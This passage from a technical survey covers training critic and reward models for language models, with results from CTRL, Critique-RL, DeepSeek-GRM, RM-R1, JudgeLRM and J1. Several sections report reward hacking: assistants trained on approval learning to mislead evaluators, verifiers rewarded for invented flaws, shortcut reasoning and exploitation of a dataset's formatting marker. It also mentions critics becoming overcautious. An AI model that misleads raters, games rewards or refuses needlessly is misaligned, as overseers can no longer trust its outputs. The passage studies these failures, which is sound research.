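
This makes the starting point important, because an untrained critic seldom leads to a successful revision. CTRL therefore has two stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The researchers run each program on its tests and give the model a hint based on the result, such as an input with the expected and actual outputs. The model writes a critique using the hint. They then remove the hint from the prompt and train the model to write the same critique without it.
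- **Reinforcement learning.** The critic trains with GRPO on the reward for successful revisions.

Xie and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, as both critic and generator, and trained on 18,820 programming problems. On CodeContests, a benchmark of hard competition problems, one round of critique and revision gave these results, as percentages of all problems:

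| Critic | Solved | Wrong program fixed | Right program broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL, supervised stage only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL, both stages | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

After the supervised stage, the critic fixed more programs but also broke more correct ones, so it solved no more problems than the untrained model. Nearly two-thirds of the gain from the reinforcement learning that followed came from breaking fewer correct programs. With five rounds of critique and revision, the share of problems solved rose to 16.24%, about twice the original figure.

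Gains were much smaller on easier benchmarks. One critique raised the pass rate from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.8% on the basic exercises in MBPP+. CTRL's critic also raised GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, although GPT-4o is a stronger generator than the one the critic had trained with. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o reached 35.4% with critiques from the untrained Qwen model and 33.4% with CTRL's.

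### Why correction alone can produce a poor judge

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested rewards of this kind on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, and watched how the critic's behaviour changed during training. They compared three:

- 1 if the revised answer was correct and 0 otherwise;
- the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original;
- 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a right one right, and 0 otherwise.

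Rewarding correct revisions made critics too conservative. They protected right answers but did little to fix wrong ones. The generator solved about two-thirds of these problems at its first attempt, so a critic that approved everything would already have received substantial reward. Subtracting the original answer's correctness from the reward did not help. This makes sense because the critique can't change the original answer, so the subtraction acts as a baseline and leaves the average gradient unchanged. The extra reward for fixing wrong answers made critics aggressive instead. Their suggestions fixed more wrong answers but also put more right ones at risk.

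With each of the three rewards, critics got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at recognising the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore added a reward for judging the original answer correctly. They first train the critic on this reward alone. They then train it on a reward for correct revisions plus 0.2 times the judgement reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the first-stage model.

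On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter generator solved 45.7% of problems without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 58.4% with one trained by Critique-RL. The CTRL critic's verdicts were correct 71.4% of the time, and the Critique-RL critic's 85.2%. Critique-RL's separate first stage may not matter much. Skipping it for a smaller model lowered the share of problems solved only from 48.6% to 47.6%, and verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 79.7%. CTRL's method reached 46.1% and 69.3% with that model, so most of the improvement in verdicts probably comes from rewarding correct verdicts, with or without a separate stage.

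It would be a mistake to expect training only on verdicts to produce good critiques. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

### What ratings and tests each leave out

Under CTRL, a critique earns nothing unless the program passes, however authoritative the critique sounds. But this works only where tests or reference answers exist, and only for faults that they detect. One of CriticGPT's published critiques concerns a function that should open files only inside a directory called /safedir. CriticGPT pointed out that the function checks whether the path begins with those characters, which also allows files in a directory called /safedir2. Under CTRL's reward, this comment would have earned nothing extra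 unless the tests happened to include such a path, whereas a rater who understood the problem could have given it full credit.

Rewarding a critic for corrections also favors whatever helps one particular generator, which may not be what a person needs to understand the fault. People also want more from code than passing tests. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of programs revised with CTRL's critiques timed out, compared with 10.5% of the originals, even though more of the revised programs passed overall.

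Ratings can cover all of this, but only as well as raters can check what they read. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that when assistants were trained on human approval, approval of their answers rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on reading questions and 14 on programming, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also became more likely to accept wrong answers with confidence. The same pressure applies to critics, perhaps more strongly, because people use critics when they have trouble finding the faults themselves.

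Raters may also reject comments that are correct. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge review comments on code they didn't maintain. She had dismissed some comments on her own code and realised only after an hour's work that they were right.

Style can also distort ratings. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025), four judges ranked a comment by ChatGPT alongside the three best human comments from a code-review site. They agreed with the site's users about which human comment was best, but preferred ChatGPT's to all three, possibly because of superficial features. Such features could also explain some of CriticGPT's 62.8% preference rate over human critics. McAleese and colleagues themselves warn that style can inflate preference rates,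 and showing raters a known bug reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) show how a reward fitted to overall preferences can go wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to review scientific papers, using a weighted sum of nine measures as the reward. Eight measured how much of a review consisted of criticism, suggestions, examples and so on, and the ninth measured how closely its wording overlapped with the paper's. They fitted the weights to people's choices between pairs of reviews and scaled them to add up to nine. Wording overlap got a weight of 8.67, while criticism got 0.01, the minimum they had allowed. They also trained a second model with equal weights and judged its reviews more substantive.

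People probably don't value overlapping words for their own sake. The raters may have preferred longer reviews, which overlap more with the paper, or they may have liked something the nine measures missed. CriticGPT's reward model takes the whole critique as input, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of measures, but it can still learn a preference for length.

### Combining the two kinds of reward

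*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) extends the idea of correction to tasks without tests. A model revises its answer several times using each critique, and the critique's reward depends on how often the revised answer beats the original in a comparison. Judging which answer is better is often easier than judging the critique itself. But any bias in the comparison passes into the critic. If the comparison is biased toward longer answers, for example, a critique that merely makes answers longer may earn a high reward.

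*Beyond Correct Patches* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels feedback on a program as good in its training data only if the revised program passes its tests and the feedback averages at least 4 on seven qualities, such as clarity and completeness. The scores came from GPT-4 rather than people, and the training used a variant of DPO, so this isn't reinforcement learning from human ratings. In a later comparison by 200 developers, beginners preferred the trained model's feedback 71.5% of the time.

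Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, went back to human ratings of critiques, this time for mathematical proofs. Their critic, or "verifier", describes the flaws in a proof and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first its reward depended only on how close this score came to an expert's, so the verifier could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score even if it had invented the flaw.

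To close it, mathematicians rated the verifier's analyses for whether the flaws were real and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings, and its prediction became part of the verifier's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $s'$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s$ is the expert's score, $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the predicted rating of the analysis, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the text follows the required format and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score supported by an invented flaw now gets no reward if the meta-verifier detects that the flaw is invented.

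The design resembles CriticGPT's, with two main differences. The meta-verifier writes an assessment before it gives a rating, and experts score each analysis by itself instead of ranking several. After the verifier was trained to earn higher ratings from the meta-verifier, the average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. Fresh expert ratings would be much better evidence that the analyses improved, because the training directly targeted the meta-verifier's ratings.

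Shao and colleagues found that checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, they replaced human labels with labels based on many samples from the verifier and meta-verifier. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had data suitable for training a critic with reinforcement learning, but used imitation instead. For *HelpSteer3*, they collected human-written feedback on more than 80,000 answers and trained the critic to reproduce it. They used a learned reward model and reinforcement learning only for a separate model that edits answers in response to the feedback. Like the human feedback it was trained on, many of the critic's critiques described an answer's quality without suggesting any improvement, which made them less useful for editing.

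### Learning from what developers do

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. Its successor, which OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models, can search the whole codebase and run code. Because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, the team tuned it to raise fewer and accepted that it would miss more bugs. They do not say what reward they used, or whether it came from a model of human ratings.

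They argue against using one model both to review code for people and to provide rewards when training a code generator. It is acceptable for a reward model to be oversensitive, and it may have extra information about the task. A model that reviews code for people has to handle unclear intentions and keep users' trust. CriticGPT's contractors rated critiques meant for people to read, so on this view their preferences would not suit a critic that only supplies rewards.

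Deployment also produces a new kind of rating. By late 2025, developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and Trębacz suggested using such reactions as a training signal. They have an advantage over paid ratings because the developer knows the code and has to live with the result. But a change shows only that the developer accepted the comment, and Trębacz reported that some people had already begun to rely on the reviewer too much. Reactions also can't reveal a bug that the reviewer never mentioned, so a critic trained on them alone could become overcautious, as CriticGPT did.

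## Training a reward model to reason before it judges

CriticGPT learned from human ratings of its critiques. A judge can instead learn from existing preference labels, with a simple rule that checks its verdicts against those labels. In January 2026, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* described this as the mainstream way to train generative reward models.

The judge writes several independent assessments of each labelled pair of answers, and GRPO makes the assessments with correct verdicts more likely and the others less likely.

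### How GRPO sets the baseline

GRPO's baseline is the average reward of all the judge's attempts at the same pair. For $G$ assessments with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of assessment $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the judge writes eight assessments, five correct (+1) and three wrong (−1). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 - 0.25^2} \approx 0.97$. Each correct assessment gets an advantage of $0.75/0.97 \approx 0.77$, and each wrong one gets $-1.25/0.97 \approx -1.29$.

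If a share $p$ of the verdicts is correct, each correct verdict gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With eight verdicts, a single correct one on a hard pair gets 2.65, and a single wrong one on an easy pair gets −2.65. If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero, as happened to CTRL's critic when no revision passed.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward, so rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantages as 1 and −1. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that this cancelled a bonus in its training runs. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a correct assessment earned 2 instead of 1 if most verdicts were right in both orders. But within a group of assessments, either every correct one got the bonus or none did. The rewards were therefore either 2 and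 0 or 1 and 0, which give the same advantages. A bonus has an effect under GRPO only if it changes the relative rewards within a group.

The full objective is PPO's clipped one, with a single advantage for the whole text:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

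Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in assessment $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for its token $t$.

### Credit for good and bad sentences alike

Since $\hat{A}_i$ has no index for the token, every token in an assessment gets the same credit. Suppose the eight assessments compare program A, which works, with program B, which crashes on an empty list. One assessment points out the crash, wrongly claims that A is slower, and picks A. The false claim and the accurate remark about the crash both get an advantage of 0.77. Another assessment points out the crash but picks B because its code is tidier, so its accurate remark gets −1.29.

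These errors partly cancel within the group. If four of the five correct assessments and one of the three wrong ones mention the crash, that remark's total credit is $4 \times 0.77 - 1.29 \approx 1.8$, assuming the assessments are equally long. If the false claim about speed appears in one correct assessment and one wrong one, its total is about −0.5. A remark's total is zero when it appears in equal shares of the correct and wrong assessments, for example in all eight.

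GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning tends to accompany correct verdicts. Often that reasoning is sound, but if people usually preferred the longer answer in the training data, GRPO will also reinforce "A is more detailed", whether or not the detail is useful.

### DeepSeek-GRM: criteria, critique, score

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM. Its main version has 27 billion parameters and starts from Google's Gemma 2. The judge first writes its own weighted criteria for the question, called principles. It then critiques the answers against those principles and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.

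In one published example, a student asked for a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies or metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM weighted analogy depth and subject coverage at 30% each, and clarity and engagement at 20% each. It rated both answers comprehensive and clear but the second one's analogies more creative, and scored the first answer 8 and the second 9. The second answer was also the one preferred in the label, but a scalar reward model trained on nearly the same preference data scored the first higher.

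The researchers chose this design after an experiment with models they hadn't trained. GPT-4o wrote principles for each test question, and the researchers kept those that led it to the correct verdict. With these principles, Gemma 2's accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions rose from 59.1% to 68.0%, compared with 64.0% when it wrote its own. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers used the answers to the test questions to select the principles. In a later, fairer test, principles written by the finished DeepSeek-GRM raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions from 76.1% to 78.1%, while GPT-4o scored 75.9% with its own unfiltered principles.

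#### Fine-tuning and the trouble with hints

The first training stage is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote three assessments for each labelled question. The researchers discarded assessments whose scores disagreed with the label. They also dropped questions as too easy if all three assessments were correct.

On some questions, the model rarely produced a correct assessment, so the researchers also used hinted sampling, in which the prompt reveals the best answer. The model wrote one hinted assessment per question, and the researchers again kept it only if its scores matched the label.

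Hinted assessments sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. A model told which answer is better can justify the choice without finding the actual error, and the filter can't catch this because the verdict is correct. After fine-tuning, the judge averaged 68.8% across four benchmarks. Leaving out the hinted assessments lowered this to 68.0%, and leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it to 67.4%. Liu and colleagues suspect that shortcuts made the hinted assessments less useful, though the two sets may also have differed in size.

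#### The reward rule

In the second stage, the judge trains with GRPO on 237,000 labelled questions. It gets no hints, so an assessment that skips the checking should earn the reward less often. Let $S_i$ be the judge's score for answer $i$, $\ell_i$ the label of that answer, and $j$ the answer with the highest label. For a question with $n$ answers, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \geq 2 \text{ and } S_j > S_i \text{ for every } i \neq j \\ 1 & \text{if } n = 1 \text{ and } S_1 = \ell_1 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

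If the second of three answers is the best, scores of 6, 8 and 7 earn a reward of 1, as do scores of 1, 10 and 2. The size of the gap and the order of the other answers don't affect the reward. Scores of 6, 8 and 8 earn −1 because a tie doesn't identify the best answer. The single-answer case covers only questions with a checkable solution, where the label is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

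The rule does not reward the judge for following the format. Liu and colleagues relied on a strong KL penalty to preserve the format the judge learned during fine-tuning. This stage took 15.6 hours on 128 A100 GPUs, or about 2,000 GPU-hours.

#### What the components contributed

Reinforcement learning raised the average from 68.8% to 69.9% with one assessment per question, and voting over several assessments raised it further. Without principles, the fully trained judge averaged 67.5%, with the largest drop on RewardBench, from 86.0% to 82.0%. This comparison can't show whether the principles helped because they were good criteria or because the judge wrote more before scoring.

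General instruction data made a bigger difference than example assessments. The fine-tuning set contained 1.07 million general instruction examples and 186,000 example assessments. Removing the instruction examples lowered the fine-tuned judge's average from 68.8% to 63.3%, while removing the assessments lowered it only to 66.1%. One likely reason is that the researchers started from a version of Gemma 2 with no instruction training. A developer who starts from a finished chat model would probably see a smaller effect.

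DeepSeek-GRM did worst on answers that are simply right or wrong. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of such answers, it scored 59.8%, while the scalar model scored 66.7%. On the programming questions it scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. Its overall score rose to 91.6% when the prompt included the reference solutions. So it could usually compare an answer with a known solution, but often couldn't work out the solution itself.

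### RM-R1: solving the problem first

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) addressed this weakness through the judge's prompt. The judge first classifies a task as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat, it writes weighted criteria, as DeepSeek-GRM does. For reasoning, which includes maths and code, it solves the problem itself before comparing the answers.

The first training stage also differs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote assessments for about 8,700 examples, but roughly a quarter had the wrong verdict. The researchers gave each of these to OpenAI's o3 with the correct verdict, and o3 wrote a corrected version. Showing o3 the verdict resembles hinted sampling and could produce the same shortcuts. The researchers trained the judge to imitate the finished set, then trained it with GRPO on 64,000 pairs.

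While preparing the data, the researchers found a flaw in Skywork, a popular preference dataset. In one part, about 30% of the dataset, every rejected answer contained a formatting marker that the preferred answers lacked. A judge could have earned full reward there just by looking for the marker, so the researchers removed that part. Most of the remaining data isn't human ratings. HelpSteer2, which people did rate, supplied only about 7,200 of roughly 72,000 pairs, and the code pairs came from deliberately inserted bugs.

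Chen and colleagues then added the components one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and tested each version on RewardBench:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original chat model | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 89.5 |
| With criteria or a solution written first | 90.1 |
| With tasks sorted into chat and reasoning | 90.8 |
| With the imitation stage before reinforcement learning | 91.4 |

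Reinforcement learning alone produced two-thirds of the total gain. Each later step added less than one percentage point, little more than the sampling error on a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. The researchers still conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough. The imitation stage did make training more stable for a 14-billion-parameter model, whose reward otherwise fell sharply near the end.

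In one of the researchers' examples, the task is to compare two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms. A judge trained without the imitation stage chose the first list because it was comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy the highest weight, classed some of the symptoms on that list as untypical, and correctly chose the second. But one of those symptoms was vision loss, a known complication of the disease. During training, this doubtful point would have received the same credit as the rest of the assessment.

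#### Breadth and depth

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly what a judge should write. They trained 8-billion-parameter judges on different kinds of example assessment. "Broad" examples covered many criteria side by side. "Deep" examples solved the problem first and then used a few criteria. Another judge, called Mix-GRM, learned from broad examples for matters of preference and deep ones for matters of correctness. All the judges then trained with GRPO, with a reward only for the verdict. The table gives their average accuracy before and after reinforcement learning (RL):

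| Example assessments | Preference, before RL | Preference, after RL | Correctness, before RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Broad | 69.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Deep | 65.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Matched to the task (Mix-GRM) | 70.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

After fine-tuning, each style was better at its own kind of task. After reinforcement learning, the deep judge matched the broad one on preference tasks, but the broad judge was still about six points behind on correctness tasks. If a developer can teach only one style, solving the problem first looks like the better choice. The mixed judge did best on both kinds of task, and Zhang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning made it match its style to the task more consistently, although the reward did not depend on style.

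### JudgeLRM: no first stage and a graded reward

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) skipped fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their training labels were GPT-4's scores for 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used human ratings only for testing.

JudgeLRM scores both answers from 1 to 10, and its reward is the sum of four parts:

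- **Format:** 1 for the correct format, −0.5 for scores outside the range and −1 for severe errors.
- **Order:** 2 if the scores put the answers in the same order as GPT-4's, and −1.5 if not.
- **Closeness:** 1 if both scores match GPT-4's exactly, 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2, and 0 otherwise.
- **Confidence:** 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

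If GPT-4 gave scores of 8 and 5 and the judge gives 7 and 5, the reward is 1 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.6. With the order reversed, the reward would be −0.5. Two assessments with the same correct verdict can therefore receive different rewards, so GRPO can learn even when every verdict in a group is correct.

On PandaLM, a test set of about 1,000 comparisons with human labels, the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM agreed with people 78.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, reached 78.7%. Trained without the closeness and confidence rewards, JudgeLRM agreed with people 75.8% of the time.

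The researchers also tried a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens. Agreement stayed the same, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 75.1 to 71.3. RM-R1's average accuracy, however, improved as its developers raised its output limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens in both training and testing. More room helps when the judge has something to work out, but a bonus for length also rewards padding. During reinforcement learning without any reward for length, DeepSeek-GRM's assessments grew most on reasoning tasks, hardly grew on chat, and became slightly shorter on safety.

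Many comparisons don't need long reasoning. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the judge answer several times without reasoning at length. They ask for detailed reasoning only if fewer than 80% of the answers agree. The answers reached 80% agreement on about 58% of their benchmark questions.

### How these judges compare in 2026

RewardBench is now so easy that it no longer separates strong models. Malik and colleagues (2026) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, mostly from new human-written prompts. A typical question has one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing scores 25%. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

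In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared Mix-GRM with earlier judges on this benchmark and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style. They report pairwise accuracy:

| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General model, prompted | 92.1 | 91.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General model, prompted | 91.1 | 93.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | Scalar reward model | 79.7 | 72.4 |
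| Mix-GRM-8B | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| RM-R1-7B | Imitation, then GRPO | 61.4 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | GRPO only | 55.6 | 78.5 |

These RewardBench 2 figures are not comparable with scores from the benchmark's own method, which requires a judge to rank the best answer above all three others. If Mix-GRM's errors on the three pairs were independent, a judge with its 77.5% accuracy per pair would get about 47% of questions right.

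A five-point gap between scores reported in different papers may come from differences in how the models were tested. RM-R1-7B scored 70.2% on RM-Bench in its developers' tests and 75.1% in Zhang and colleagues'. DeepSeek-GRM-16B scored 82.9% on the original RewardBench in its developers' tests and 76.8% in Zhang and colleagues'.

The general models' lead is too big for this to explain. These models are far larger than the trained judges, so the table doesn't show that training judges is pointless. But someone who wants the most accurate judge and can afford a strong general model should try prompting it first.

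NVIDIA's 235-billion-parameter judge, which starts from the reasoning model Qwen3, is one of the strongest larger judges trained with GRPO. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the judge's training on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and human votes from a public chatbot-comparison site. Its accuracy rose steadily during training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the judge scored 87.3% on RM-Bench and 87.4% on a subset of JudgeBench. Its RM-Bench score is higher than those of the smaller judges but lower than those of the general models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

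The same report describes a newer judge trained from the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Like JudgeLRM, it is rewarded both for ranking correctly and for giving scores close to the labels. Rewarding close scores keeps a training signal in the 78% of groups where every assessment picks the same side.

Scalar models remain competitive. In *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, Bradley–Terry models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs, outperformed generative reward models across seven benchmarks. *RMGAP* (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could adapt to different preferences, and the best reached only 70.0% pairwise accuracy. Scalar models offered the best balance of accuracy and consistency, and generative models did much worse on writing tasks.

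Generative models have their clearest advantage where an answer can be checked by reasoning. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests judgements of long answers. Most of the top models were scalar, but generative models did better on mathematical reasoning, where most scalar models scored only around 70%. A year earlier, DeepSeek-GRM had scored lower than a scalar model on this kind of question.

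## Choosing verdicts, paired scores or single scores

RM-R1 ends its assessment by naming the better of two answers, and JudgeLRM gives each of the two a score. A judge can also score a single answer without comparing it to another. Developers can train all three kinds of judge from the same preference labels, but the judges have different uses and make different mistakes.

### Which uses need which output

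Verdicts are enough to measure how often one model's answers beat another's. Paired scores also give a rough measure of how much better the winner is, but an answer's score depends on the answer it is paired with, so the same answer might get 8 next to a weak answer and 6 next to a strong one.

Many policy-training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, need one number for each output. A developer can get these numbers from verdicts by comparing every output with every other and counting each output's wins. That takes 28 comparisons for eight outputs and 120 for sixteen, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A single-score judge needs only eight or sixteen assessments. Single scores also work well for filtering out bad answers.

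Some developers use both single and paired scoring. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot system with two scalar reward models, one that scores single responses and one that compares pairs. Only the single scores guide reinforcement learning, but both models are used to measure the resulting policy's win rate. A policy that exploits the first model may still score poorly on the second.

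### J1: one dataset, several formats

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compared these formats by training judges on the same 22,000 pairs of answers, none of them rated by people. About 17,000 pairs started from real requests to chatbots. A language model altered each request and answered the altered version, and that answer became the rejected one. The other 5,000 pairs came from maths problems, each with a wrong solution as the rejected answer. The answers in such pairs probably differ more clearly than those in pairs that people have to rate, so the experiment is better evidence about the formats than about learning human preferences.

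All the judges were trained with GRPO. One gave a verdict and received a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. Another scored both answers from 0 to 10 and received 1 if the preferred answer got the higher score. A third gave scores and a verdict, but only the verdict determined its reward. The 8-billion-parameter versions reached 59.2%, 59.7% and 59.3% respectively on PPE Correctness, so asking for scores instead of a verdict did not reduce performance on that benchmark.

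The single-score judge assesses and scores each answer separately, because the researchers split each pair into two prompts. If the preferred answer gets the higher score, such as 7.5 against 6, both assessments receive a reward of 1. If the scores are equal or in the wrong order, both receive 0. The training data has no target score for either answer.

### Making single scores learn more reliably

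Under this rule, an assessment's reward depends partly on luck. A careless score of 3 for a good answer earns full reward if the other answer happens to get 2. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reduces this luck by sampling several assessments of each answer and comparing each score with the other answer's average score. *PaTaRM* (2025) uses a similar comparison.

Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 8, 7, 7 and 5, which average 6.75, and the rejected one gets 7, 6, 6 and 4, which average 5.75. The preferred answer's 8, 7 and 7 are above 5.75, so each gets a reward of 1, while its 5 gets −1. The rejected answer's 6, 6 and 4 are below 6.75, so each gets 1, while its 7 gets −1. GRPO compares only assessments of the same answer, so the preferred answer's 5 gets an advantage of −1.73 and its other three scores get 0.58 each.

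Song and colleagues tried rewarding the size of the gap between scores as well as their order, using the Bradley–Terry probability as the reward, and training collapsed. The reward kept rising as the scores moved apart, even when their order was already right, and the researchers think GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplified the effect. A fixed margin worked better. If people had called an answer "much better", its score had to exceed the rejected answer's average by more than one point, and the rejected answer's score had to be more than one point below the preferred answer's average. For answers rated only "better", any lead was enough.

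Scores learned this way are comparable only among answers to the same prompt, because every training comparison is within a prompt. A 7 for a poem may not mean the same as a 7 for a proof. This doesn't matter for GRPO, whose baseline is also specific to the prompt. But a developer who wants to discard every answer scoring below 6 across a dataset would need some individual human ratings to set the scale.

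### Position bias in J1

A pairwise judge may change its verdict when the answers swap places. Whitehouse and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained one judge on both orders of every pair, rewarding each verdict separately. For another, they gave the reward only if the judge was right in both orders. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter judges on PPE Correctness:

| Judge | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Flips or ties |
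|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Pairwise, trained on one random order | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Pairwise, rewarded only if right in both | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Single score, untrained | 55.5 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| Single score, trained | 58.5 | 53.8 | 9.4 |

For pairwise judges, the last column gives the share of verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places. For single-score judges, it gives the share of pairs with equal scores, and the average counts each tie as half right.

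Training on both orders barely reduced how often the judge's verdict flipped between them, because the reward didn't favor consistency over always picking the first answer. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it averages 0.5, the same as random guessing. If the reward instead requires both verdicts to be right, always picking the first answer gets 0, guessing separately in each order averages 0.25, and picking an answer at random but sticking with it averages 0.5. This reward favors consistency even when the judge can't tell which answer is better.

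Average accuracy doesn't show how often a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that each flipped pair contributes exactly 50% to an average over both orders. The judge trained on both orders had the highest average in the table, yet more than a third of its verdicts depended on which answer came first.

### Why a tie is not the same as a flip

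A pairwise judge's verdict can flip when the two outputs are shown in the opposite order, and someone who asks the judge only once can't tell whether it would. In policy training, a verdict that depends on order makes one output more likely for a reason unrelated to quality. If the software tends to list a certain kind of output first, these errors won't cancel out.

A tie is visible immediately. Both outputs get the same reward, so training favours neither, which wastes some computation but doesn't teach the policy anything false. Ties are also easy to break by averaging several scores, as Whitehouse and colleagues also found. Song and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judge tied on 8.2% of pairs with one score per answer, 2.3% with two and 0.47% with eight.

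The trained judges in the table have nearly the same average accuracy, so the single-score judge doesn't judge better just because it ties less often than a pairwise judge flips. Compared with the pairwise judge rewarded for both orders, the single-score judge was right on about 10% more of the pairs and wrong on about 9% more. Picking a winner at random for most of the flipped pairs, and keeping it in both orders, would have done about as well. A developer can detect a flip by swapping the answers, but can't detect a single-score judge's mistakes that way.

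Among larger judges, neither the single-score nor the pairwise type is consistently more accurate on average. Counting ties as half right, the single-score judge reached about 76% at 32 billion parameters and the pairwise judge 74%. At 70 billion, the single-score judge reached 72% and the pairwise judge 73%. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on both tasks at once. Its accuracy with pairs rose from 74.6% to 76.8%, and the share of pairs it ordered correctly with single scores rose from 69.3% to 70.6%. A developer who needs both outputs may therefore need only one model.

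Human labels give a similar result. Song and colleagues trained several versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on about 21,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, leaving out pairs with only a slight preference. The pairwise judge scored higher than the single-score judge on RM-Bench (84.3% versus 79.6%) but lower on JudgeBench (71.1% versus 74.6%). Both beat a scalar model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, which scored 74.3% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench. Seeing both answers at once may help with the subtle differences in RM-Bench.

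### REAL: a reward that knows 4 is close to 5

When people have given individual ratings, a right-or-wrong reward discards some of the information in them. If the human rating is 5, a judge that predicts 4 earns no more than one that predicts 1. If a group of assessments contains several 4s and several 1s but no 5, every reward is zero and the group provides no training signal for GRPO.

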